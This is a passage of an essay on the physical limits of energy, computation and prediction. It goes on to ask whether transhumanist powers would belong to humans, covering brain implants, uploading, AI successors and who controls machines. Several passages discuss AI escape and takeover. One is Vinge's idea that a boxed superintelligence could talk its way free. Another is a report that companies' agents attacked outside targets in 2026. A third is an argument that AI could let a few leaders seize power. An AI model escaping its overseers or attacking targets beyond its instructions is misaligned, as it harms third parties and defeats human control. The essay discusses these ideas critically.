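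In a talk, *The far future of intelligent life across the universe*, Stuart Armstrong proposes collecting the Sun's light in space with mirrors made from the planet Mercury. He calculates that half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would make a layer about half a millimetre thick. Lifting that material out of Mercury's gravity would take at least 1.8 × 10^30 joules. Humanity's present power supply would need three billion years to provide this, but the Sun gives off as much in 80 minutes. The first mirrors would therefore have to power the making of the next ones. Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimated that the job could take about 31 years, assuming machines that can mine a planet and copy themselves, which nobody has built.

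People might release energy from matter faster than the Sun does, so the Sun's output is a reference point rather than a strict limit. Ord notes that stars turn less than 0.1 percent of their mass into starlight, whereas matter spiralling into a black hole can turn 5.7 percent of its mass into light. The strict limit is set by E = mc². If people could convert the entire mass of the solar system into energy without loss, energy use that doubled every year would still exhaust it in about 87 years, and use that grew 2.3 percent a year would exhaust it in about 2,500 years.

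### Why expansion into space cannot keep up

If humanity's energy use doubled every year, it would reach the Sun's entire output after about 44 years. The next doubling would require a second Sun within a year, but the nearest Sun-like star is more than four light-years away.

Expansion into space supports slower percentage growth the longer it continues. Nothing travels faster than light, so after t years a civilization can occupy at most a sphere with a radius of t light-years. The sphere's volume is proportional to t³, so its percentage growth rate is 3/t, which is 3 percent a year after 100 years and 0.3 percent after 1,000. New territory could therefore support growth of 2.3 percent a year for at most 130 years. The limit is tighter in our galaxy because most stars lie in a thin disc, so beyond about a thousand light-years the number of stars within reach grows more like the square of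 the distance.

The table uses Ord's figures for the light of all the stars in our galaxy and in every galaxy within reach.

| Source of power | Watts | Time to match it at 2.3% a year | Time at yearly doubling | How long light takes to get there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun | 4 × 10^26 | 1,350 years | 44 years | 8 minutes |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10^37 | 2,460 years | 81 years | about 75,000 years to the far side |
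| All reachable galaxies | 4 × 10^46 | 3,370 years | 111 years | 30 billion years to half of them |

Even modest exponential growth in energy use would require all the galaxy's light tens of thousands of years before anyone could have crossed the galaxy. People could still get more value from each unit of energy, but energy use can't keep growing exponentially.

Even with unlimited time, a civilization could reach only a finite number of galaxies. Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, a light signal sent today could eventually reach only galaxies that are now within 16.5 billion light-years. Ord estimates that there are about 20 billion of these, less than 5 percent of the galaxies we can see. About three become unreachable each year. This is no reason to hurry, since a delay of a million years would reduce the number of reachable galaxies by only about 0.02 percent.

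If ships can hold a steady speed, the number of galaxies they can reach grows with the cube of that speed. At a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach about 20 million, a thousandth of the number reachable at light speed.

Armstrong and Sandberg, in *Eternity in six hours*, nevertheless call launching a colonisation of the whole reachable universe "a relatively simple task for a star-spanning civilization". The title refers to the energy needed, about six hours of the Sun's output. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, *What are the claims arguments made in Eternity in six hours*, they count 116 million reachable galaxies for probes travelling at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80 percent and 4.13 billion at 99 percent. These counts are lower than Ord's rule implies, partly because a coasting probe gradually slows relative to the galaxies it passes, whereas Ord assumes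 that ships speed up again along the way.

The launch would be quick, but the probes would have to survive for millions or billions of years, then brake and build a settlement from whatever materials they found. If Armstrong and Sandberg are right, a civilization that could harness the energy of its own star would have the resources to send them, but it would wait billions of years for most of the results.

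### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

A civilization with a fixed supply of energy could still advance by using it more efficiently. For computing, the physicist Rolf Landauer found in 1961 that there is a minimum price for erasing information. Erasing one bit, a single 0 or 1, releases at least this much heat:

Q = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per degree, and T is the temperature in degrees above absolute zero. At room temperature, about 300 degrees on this scale, the minimum is 2.87 × 10^-21 joules, the same figure as in *Dissipative Learning* (2026).

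Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), explains why erasing a bit can produce heat. The laws of motion never turn two different states of the world into exactly the same state, so the information in an erased bit must go somewhere. If it doesn't go into another part of the computer's memory, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. The RTX 4090 graphics card draws about 450 watts for 660 trillion calculations a second, so each calculation uses about 240 million times the minimum for erasing one bit. A single calculation probably erases hundreds or thousands of bits, so chips could become perhaps a hundred thousand to a million times more efficient. If efficiency doubled every two and a half years, even a millionfold improvement would take only fifty years, so this limit is much closer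 than the one set by the Sun's output.

The minimum applies to erasing bits, and computers can in principle compute without erasing any. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. If it outputs 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, so information is lost. A reversible version passes on both inputs and records the result in a third bit, so it can also run backwards. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that every computation can be done reversibly. The computer keeps a record of each step, copies the answer, and then runs in reverse, which returns the record to its blank state without erasing any bits.

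*The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (2026) notes that a simple way of making computations reversible can require exponentially more memory, though researchers have since found better trade-offs between memory and time. According to *Improving the efficiency of finite-time memory erasure with potential barrier shaping* (2025), erasing a bit in any finite time releases more heat than Landauer's minimum, which applies only to an almost infinitely slow process. Real computers also make errors, and correcting an error means getting rid of the wrong bit. Lloyd concludes that in practice every computer will give off some heat.

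Cooling a computer also lowers the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. In deep space, where the background temperature is 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the minimum is about a hundredth of its value on Earth. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reviews objections to the principle and describes a scheme in which erasure still consumes a resource, but that resource is angular momentum instead of energy.

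Landauer's limit would allow a great deal of computation even if nobody ever built a reversible computer. At room temperature, humanity's present power supply could power about 7 × 10^33 bit erasures a second. If each calculation took a thousand erasures, this would be enough to run forty thousand brains for every living person, using Kurzweil's figure of 2 × 10^16 calculations a second per brain.

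### The fastest possible kilogram

Lloyd also asked how fast one kilogram of matter could compute. He used a theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin, which states that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy takes at least πħ/2E seconds to change into a completely distinguishable state. Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. If every operation requires such a change, a computer can perform at most this many operations a second:

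2E / πħ

One kilogram of matter converted entirely into energy gives 9 × 10^16 joules, which limits a computer of that mass to about 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Splitting the energy among many processors doesn't change the total, because each one then runs more slowly.

Nobody could use such a computer. Its contents would be radiation at about 600 million degrees, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, this laptop-sized object would have to shed 4 × 10^26 watts of heat to correct the errors, about as much as the Sun gives off.

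Lloyd estimated that a computer made from a kilogram of ordinary matter, storing about one bit in each atom, could perform 10^40 operations a second. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, the computer would give off more than a hundred times as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun. It would overheat long before it reached its top speed unless nearly all of its operations were reversible. Conventional computers are far slower, partly because each logical operation moves millions of electrons, as *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) points out.

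Lloyd's speed limit is also less strict than it looks. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes theoretical quantum systems that compute arbitrarily fast for their energy as the number of steps grows. Jordan concluded that energy alone does not limit the speed of computation, and that deriving a limit also requires assumptions about how densely matter can hold information and how fast signals can travel. These assumptions are reasonable, but because the limit depends on them, 5 × 10^50 operations per second for a kilogram is an estimate rather than a law of nature.

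Jacob Bekenstein proposed a stricter limit on memory in 1981. A sphere of radius R that contains total energy E, including the energy in its mass, can hold at most this many bits:

2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

The Bekenstein bound limits the information in a sphere of radius R and mass m to 2πcRm/(ħ ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For a kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, the limit is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. Seth Lloyd's hypothetical one-kilogram computer would hold only about 2 × 10^31 bits, because he assumed that its memory consists of radiation filling a litre.

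Bekenstein reasoned that dropping an object that exceeded this bound into a black hole would reduce the total disorder of the universe, violating the second law of thermodynamics. Physicists have since proved a version of the bound for situations where gravity is weak, and nobody knows a way around it. Adding energy raises the capacity only until the sphere collapses into a black hole. After that, storing more information requires a larger black hole, and doubling its radius only quadruples what it can hold. A mind with infinitely many distinct memories therefore could not fit into a finite space with finite energy.

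### Could thinking go on forever?

In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way for a civilization to make a finite supply of energy last forever. As the universe cooled, living things could think more and more slowly and hibernate for longer and longer. Each thought would use less energy than the one before, so a finite supply could be enough for infinitely many thoughts.

Dyson's plan needs a universe that keeps getting colder. If the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, faint radiation from the cosmic horizon will keep the temperature from falling below about 10^-30 kelvin, so erasing a bit will always take a minimum amount of energy. According to *The Beginning and the End* (2013), Dyson accepted that his plan fails if the acceleration continues, though he argued that analogue computers might still make the main idea work.

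In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman calculated how much computing would be possible in the entire future. They imagined machines spreading out at nearly the speed of light, turning matter into radiation and beaming it home. Only machines that went no more than halfway to the horizon could send anything back, and the radiation would lose energy on the way. They found that one place could collect about 3.5 × 10^67 joules, enough to process about 1.35 × 10^120 bits.

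From this they concluded that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years. Reaching their total from a single bit takes about 400 doublings, or 600 years at eighteen months each. At one doubling a year, it would take 400 years.

Their calculation assumes that every bit requires energy, so a reversible computer might avoid part of the limit. But its memory would still be finite. Scott Aaronson's *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World* cites an argument that no single experiment in an accelerating universe can use more than about 10^122 bits. A computer with finite memory has a finite number of states, so if it ran forever without outside input, it would eventually repeat itself.

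All this assumes that the expansion keeps accelerating, as in the standard model of cosmology. Ord explains that if dark energy, the cause of the acceleration, faded enough, there would be no finite limit on the number of reachable galaxies, and Dyson's plan might work. In 2025 astronomers working on DESI, a large survey of galaxies, reported hints that dark energy is weakening, but this does not show that the acceleration will end. Even if it did end, Ord adds, most matter might decay before anyone reached it, and other civilizations might already have taken some of it. An infinite future therefore cannot be ruled out, but it would depend on how dark energy behaves, which greater intelligence probably could not change.

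### Problems that no computer can solve

Some limits would remain however much memory and speed computers had. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program H could do this. Someone could then write another program, D, that reads the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program will stop when given its own text as input. D then runs forever if H predicts that the program will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. When D reads its own text, H must be wrong about D, whichever answer H gives.

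Turing's proof applies to people and superintelligences alike, provided they work by following definite procedures. It rules out a method that can analyze every program, but this limit seldom matters in practice because many individual programs are easy to analyze. Programmers can also write software so that its behavior is easy to prove, which is more useful than being able to analyze any program.

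Other problems are solvable in principle but seem to take too long. Suppose a company has to make 400 yes-or-no decisions, each of which affects the others, and wants the best combination. It has 2^400, or about 2.6 × 10^120, combinations to choose from. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, calculated that everything in the visible universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang. A computer a trillion times faster than another could handle only 40 more decisions in the same time if both checked every combination. Quantum computers would roughly double the number of decisions that a blind search can handle, but the search time would still grow exponentially.

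Most computer scientists believe that many such problems have no fast solution, though nobody has proved it. Mathematicians do have a proof for chess on boards of unlimited size, where the time needed to determine the winner can grow exponentially with the size of the board. In practice, people often avoid the search. Programs routinely solve scheduling and design problems with many thousands of variables by exploiting their structure, and a delivery company usually accepts a route that is almost the shortest. A smarter machine would presumably find more of these shortcuts. But some of today's ciphers might remain unbreakable even for a superintelligence, which would have to steal the key or trick somebody into revealing it.

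### Chaos

Prediction has a different limit. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting states soon develop very differently, because the gap between them grows exponentially. Let τ be the time in which an error grows e-fold, or about 2.7 times. If the first measurement has an error of δ and a forecast is useless once the error reaches Δ, the forecast lasts for:

t = τ ln(Δ/δ)

Each millionfold improvement in measurement precision divides δ by a million and lengthens the forecast by only τ × ln(1,000,000), or about 14τ.

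How much further ahead a better measurement lets us predict depends on τ. For the orbits of the planets, τ is about five million years, so the better measurement would extend the forecast by about seventy million years. If errors in a weather forecast grew e-fold every two days, it would add four weeks. The real gain would probably be smaller, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large storms. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that weather forecasts might therefore be limited to a few weeks, however finely anyone measured the air. Quantum physics also prevents infinitely precise measurements.

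Someone who can control a system doesn't need to predict it as far ahead as someone who can only watch it. A cyclist could never calculate every wobble of a long ride in advance but stays upright by correcting each one as it comes. A civilization with enough machines might steer storms in a similar way, so chaos limits foresight more than it limits power.

### Which kind of "unlimited" survives

Defenders of the promised powers can accept all these limits and reply that we are enormously far from reaching them. *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation* compares the 10^120 operations of the universe so far with the roughly 10^30 performed by all the computers people had built. This comparison favors the defenders because it treats every particle in the visible universe as part of a computer, but their reply also works with much smaller numbers. If today's 8.2 billion people shared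 the Sun's output equally, each would have about 2,500 times as much power as all of humanity uses now.

Infinite powers would require physics or a cosmic future different from those the evidence now supports, and endless exponential growth in energy or computing would require signals faster than light. Finite powers far beyond anything people now need remain possible, at least for energy, materials and computing. Even these would not allow people to have a quick conversation with someone near another star, reliably forecast the weather for a particular day next year, or break every code.

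Even these powers might not feel unlimited if enough beings shared them. If the population doubled every 25 years, each person's share of the Sun's output would fall to the power an average person uses today after about 1,100 years. Digital minds that doubled in number every year would reach that point in 44 years.

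## Whether the powers would belong to human beings

Each of today's 8.2 billion people could receive an equal share of the Sun's energy only if people still exist and whoever controls the energy hands it over. Transhumanists have proposed four main ways for humans to share in the new powers: joining their brains to machines, moving their minds into computers, improving their own biology, and having superintelligent machines carry out their wishes.

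### Joining brains to machines

In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Kurzweil expects that from the late 2030s, robots in the brain, each the size of a red blood cell, will wirelessly connect its top layer to artificial neurons in the cloud. Because intelligence would no longer have to fit inside a skull, he thinks it could increase a millionfold by 2045. He tells people who fear competition from AI that it is "not an alien invasion" but evolves from within us.

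In 1993, Vinge thought a link between brain and computer carrying 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only choose from menus, and that the optic nerve might carry a million. But using the optic nerve would require engineers to place a huge web of electrodes very precisely, and adding a fast connection to the ones the brain already has would be far harder. He suggested letting the connection grow along with an embryo's brain, starting with animals, though this would not help anyone already born.

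Neuralink's first human implant, in January 2024, had 1,024 electrodes, or about one for every 16 million neurons in the cortex. It let a paralysed man move a cursor by thinking. Kurzweil's robots would need far more connections. The robots would also have to fit through the narrowest capillaries, which red blood cells can pass through only by bending.

If the robots work and a person's intelligence grows a millionfold, measured by the amount of thinking done, the original brain will do only a millionth of the thinking. Whether the person has become more powerful depends on whether the rest of the system is also that person. Kurzweil said on Science Friday that people will be able to shift their awareness between the brain and the cloud. If he is wrong, the person will only have gained a very intelligent adviser.

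A machine adviser may also come to perform about as well without the person it advises. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won a chess tournament against teams that included grandmasters, which seemed to support Vinge's hopes for teams of humans and computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little.

### Would an upload be you?

An upload would have to simulate a person's brain in enough detail to think and act as that person would. In 2024 researchers published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a wiring map doesn't record everything that affects how a neuron responds. Sam Altman has nevertheless signed up with Nectome, a company that aims to preserve brains for uploading.

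Mind uploading would benefit a customer only if the scan captured enough detail, the simulation were conscious, and the simulation were the same person as the customer. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, denies that it would be the same person. Torres argues that anyone can copy a program, but if two copies were both the customer and one died, the customer would be both alive and dead. Torres concludes that nobody can upload a self, and quotes the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who calls uploading an expensive form of suicide.

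The argument shows that two copies can't both be you, but it doesn't rule out that a single upload replacing your brain would be you. Biological people might also be divisible. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined surgeons putting the two halves of a brain into two bodies, each of which wakes up with the original person's memories and character. Neither can be identical to the original, since they are two different people. But Parfit thought dividing in this way would be about as good as ordinary survival, and concluded that identity is not what matters.

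A scan that leaves the brain intact is a harder case for people who hope to live forever by uploading. The original person keeps ageing while the upload begins a separate life. The upload is perhaps like a very close relative, but it does not extend the original person's life. If the scan had destroyed the brain, the upload would have been exactly the same, and it is hard to see how killing the person could have moved them into it.

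Gradual replacement looks more promising. In *Mind Children*, Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that simulates the brain of a conscious patient one layer at a time and removes each layer once the patient can't tell the simulation from the original. Chalmers imagined replacing one percent of the brain every month for a hundred months. If the person survives every step, they survive the whole process, and Chalmers said he would be happy to undergo it. But small changes can add up to a large one. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, about 54 percent thought or leaned towards thinking that replacing a brain with a digital copy is death, and 27 percent that it is survival.

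Kurzweil also hopes to bring back his father. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that he has kept 50 boxes of his father's letters, music, bills and other papers, and expects an AI to combine them with DNA from the grave and living people's memories. According to Mediafax, he predicts similar copies of living people, which he calls "You 2", based on the messages, photographs and videos they leave online. A copy of his father might comfort him, but it would lack anything his father never told anyone or wrote down, unless the AI made it up.

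Even without copying, a person might change too much. Vinge thought that a mind of fixed capacity would become something like a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, so anyone who wants to live indefinitely has to keep growing. He then asked what fellow-feeling the enlarged mind could have with the original. In Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2010), a posthuman writes to a present-day human as "a coming phase of you" and compares the change to a flower growing from a seed. Adults usually regard the child they once were as themselves, though they remember little of it. But unlike a posthuman, an adult is a kind of being that people already know.

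### Better biology

Biological enhancement avoids most of these puzzles, because the same brain continues to live. The philosopher David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, wants to use it to abolish suffering. He argues in *The Hedonistic Imperative* that pain and anxiety spread because they helped genes to reproduce, and that feedback in the nervous system soon returns most people to their usual mood. Many would be bored or depressed even amid abundance. Pearce proposes changing genes so that people's moods still rise and fall, but only between degrees of well-being.

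For this to work, milder pleasure would have to warn people as effectively as pain does now. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman with a rare mutation, feels hardly any pain or anxiety and is reportedly cheerful. She has sometimes noticed she was burning herself only when she smelled her skin burning.

Biological enhancement is also slow. Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2014 that choosing the most promising of ten embryos could add at most eleven or twelve IQ points. The child would then need about twenty years to grow up, and the parents' own intelligence would not change. If an intelligence explosion takes only a few years, enhanced humans will arrive too late to direct it.

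### Machines that grant wishes

People might not need to change if superintelligent machines obeyed them. Vinge described a willing slave a thousand times as capable as its owner, which could satisfy every "safe" wish and still have 99.9 percent of its time to itself. He found the idea wonderful but did not expect it to happen. If jailers who thought a million times more slowly than you locked you in a house, he wrote, you would eventually give them advice that happened to set you free. He also thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would make it less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favor the dangerous machines.

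Vinge argued that such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. But engineers, unlike rabbits, can try to choose the goals of what they design. Competition does not entirely favor unrestricted machines either, since a company has little use for a brilliant system that ignores instructions. However, a company may deploy a system that it mistakenly believes will obey. In 2026, companies' agents attacked outside targets without the companies intending it.

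Even the owner of an obedient machine would have great power only in the sense that a small child with rich and loving parents has great wealth. Vinge thought people would live in a universe they never really understood, "filled with benevolent gods". Whoever decided which wishes were safe to grant would have more reliable power than the people making the wishes.

### Successors and competitors

Vinge doubted that people would remain in charge. He predicted the end of the human era and considered physical extinction possible, though not necessarily the worst outcome. Machines might keep human-level minds as components. Some of these minds might only process signals, and others might be so devoted to a single task that we would now consider them mentally ill. His best hope was that humans would become their own successors and treat those who stayed unaltered kindly. He cited a rule he attributed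 to Good, "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors", but admitted that it was hard to say what anyone would gain by following it.

Moravec accepted that intelligent robots would replace humans. He regarded them as humanity's children, who would carry on its culture in a stronger form, and wrote in *Robot* (1999) that we should bow out when we can no longer contribute. Parents often take comfort in being outlived by their children, but they normally expect to grow old first. Moravec's comparison works only if the robots inherit something we value and let us live out our lives before they replace us.

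Hanson expects the successors to be copies of us. In *The Age of Em* (2016) he describes a world in which companies can copy uploaded workers, or "ems", as easily as software. If it costs a dollar an hour to run an uploaded accountant whose work is worth fifty, companies will make more copies until the work is worth little more than a dollar, and a human accountant can't live on that. Most ems would descend from fewer than a thousand unusually productive people. Ordinary humans could live well only if they owned assets. In an economy that doubled every month, $10,000 that grew at the same rate would become about $41 million in a year.

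Hanson thinks the ems would have reasons to respect human property, since they would rely on the same laws among themselves. But a typical em would think about a thousand times as fast as a human, so one year for human owners would feel like a thousand to the ems, and few legal systems have protected absentee landlords for that long.

It is also unclear whether the ems would have good lives. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, warns against judging their lives by how we would feel if we had to work constantly and never saw our families again. The workers' own feelings are what matter, and employers might copy only people who loved the job.

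In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), Bostrom described an even bleaker possibility, in which minds that gave up much of what people value might gradually displace those that did not, because play, art and conversation take time that a competitor could spend on growing. People might also hand over their arithmetic, then their speaking, then their planning to outside programs, until no conscious person was left to enjoy the results. Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, applies similar reasoning to AI, suggesting that machines with no respect for human life and property might defeat machines that tried to protect people.

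Sotala compares such machines with the molecules in a 1960s experiment. Sol Spiegelman gave a virus's genetic material everything it needed to copy itself in a test tube, and repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh tube. After 74 transfers, the molecules had lost more than four-fifths of their length, because they no longer needed the genes for infecting bacteria and shorter molecules copied faster.

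A group that grows more slowly than its competitors can survive as long as they don't take its resources. Suppose two equally large groups share an economy, and one doubles its energy use every year while the other spends some of its income on art and grows by only 90 percent a year. After about 45 years, the two groups together use the Sun's entire output. The slower group still has about 9 percent of it, more than a trillion times what humanity uses now.

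Bostrom's remedy was a "singleton", a single decision-making power at the top that could stop destructive competition. It might be a democratic world government, a dictator or a machine. The more securely a singleton shuts out rivals, the harder it would be to remove a bad one.

### What stays scarce

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about what people would still lack if all this went well and they lived in peace at technological maturity, with nearly every feasible technology at their disposal. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* describes two of the book's scenarios. In the milder one, machines do all economically valuable work at almost no cost. In the more radical one, machines are also better than people at things like bringing up children.

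Status would remain scarce, because only a tenth of the population can be in the top tenth, whatever the technology. Some people might keep working to get ahead of their neighbours, who would then have to work too to keep up. Unique things would also stay scarce. A machine could copy a Vermeer atom by atom, but collectors care whether he painted it himself, and only about three dozen such paintings exist. Bostrom also notes that people would have to agree to limit population growth to keep average incomes high.

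He worries more about purpose. If a pill gave you all the benefits of exercise, you would no longer need to exercise, and a machine could choose a better present for your friend than you could. People who play games already solve this by setting themselves goals and forbidding the easy methods. Other people can also give you a purpose that machines can't fulfil. Your daughter, for example, may want you to read to her, and not a better storyteller. Kurzweil also expects that people's main struggle will be to find purpose and meaning.

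Other people would limit everyone's power even if nothing were scarce. Two siblings may want opposite things done with their father's papers, and only one can get their way. A machine that rewires someone's brain can't make them love you freely, and they have a right to refuse the treatment. If anyone could make anything, societies would have to stop people from making plagues. A private virtual world for each person could satisfy many conflicting wishes, but not those of people who care what happens in the shared world.

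### Who would control the machines

A small group might keep the powers for itself. One of Vinge's informal reviewers warned that amplifying the intelligence of individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge added that millions of years of evolution make people see competition as deadly. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, asks who will own the computers that run digital minds, and argues that technology billionaires will never let the masses join them.

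Torres offers little evidence for "never". Mobile phones began as luxuries, and most adults in the world now have one because companies make more money by selling to more people. But the owner of a server could switch off, copy or edit the people on it, which no phone company can do to its customers. Cheap access to uploading would not be enough without strong legal rights for uploads. People would need similar protection if they had to rent Kurzweil's artificial neurons.

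Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. Tom Davidson and two colleagues argued in 2025 that AI systems could replace these people, letting a few leaders, or even one, seize and hold a country. Spreading control of AI more widely would reduce this danger but bring back the competition that Bostrom feared.

### Torres's objection and the replies

Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction, thinks many transhumanists want to replace humanity. *Digital Eugenics* distinguishes "terminal" extinction, in which our species dies out, from "final" extinction, in which it also leaves no successors. Someone who opposes only final extinction can promise to prevent "human extinction", meaning the final kind, while working to make *Homo sapiens* disappear.

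Humanity's powers could become almost boundless with no human beings alive to use them. This is easy to miss because some definitions of "humanity" include machines. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, points out that Bostrom has defined it as intelligent life that originates from Earth. By that definition, a machine that killed everyone and took over the planet would itself be humanity. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include non-biological descendants only if their moral status is at least comparable to ours.

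Some people openly favor replacement. Torres cites the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argues that we should engineer our own extinction once the same resources could support artificial creatures with better lives. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in San Francisco in 2025 on creating a "worthy successor" to humankind. But Torres also counts Yudkowsky among them, who once wrote that he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only reliable way to create caring, godlike minds. Yudkowsky was answering a hypothetical question, and he now campaigns to stop companies from building superintelligence because he expects it to kill everyone. Altman wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people", not entities that replace them. Torres contrasts this with a 2017 post in which Altman said that humans would either merge with AI or fade away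 after creating it.

Transhumanists usually reply that enhancement would be voluntary. The posthuman in Bostrom's letter describes its life so that the reader "may choose it", and Amodei calls for "biological freedom", under which everyone could decide what they want to become. Torres regards "biological freedom" as a less alarming name for the old Extropian demand for the freedom to become posthuman. Torres may well be right, but demanding the freedom to change oneself does not imply a plan to change other people.

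Transhumanists also reply that enhancement continues what people have always done. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) writes that the desire for new capacities is as old as our species. Torres accepts stone tools, pacemakers and cochlear implants, and objects only to technology that would turn people into something completely different. That distinction is reasonable, though nobody has said where to draw the line. Bostrom's history doesn't settle the matter, because people have also long desired harmful things, such as conquest.

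Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, doubts that the reassurances are sincere. She cites a 2002 strategy document in which the transhumanist James Hughes argued that the movement would win more support if it backed government action to make the technologies safe, effective and fairly distributed. But a policy can be both popular and sincerely meant, and fair distribution would address Torres's question about ownership.

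Torres has not always opposed transhumanism. Writing as Verdoux (2009), Torres argued in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future* that technology had made the world more dangerous but that enhancing people was still the safest available option. The voluntary reply is also compatible with Torres's present view, which is that extinction is bad, with some qualifications, only because of the suffering and early deaths it causes. On that view, extinction would not be bad if everyone freely chose to have no children, and it is then hard to see why it would be bad in itself if everyone freely chose to become posthuman.

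A great deal therefore depends on how free the choice would be. At the TED 2026 conference, according to the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), the speaker D. Scott Phoenix predicted that people will see a colleague get a brain chip first, hold out for a while, as they did with the smartphone, and then give in because "the advantages of integration will be hard to compete with". Nobody would have to force them, but they might lose their jobs if they refused. People who refuse smartphones today can still work, rent a home and vote, though parking a car is getting harder. Those who refused a millionfold gain in intelligence would need laws to protect their income and property, and most voters, or whoever made the laws by then, might already have the chip.
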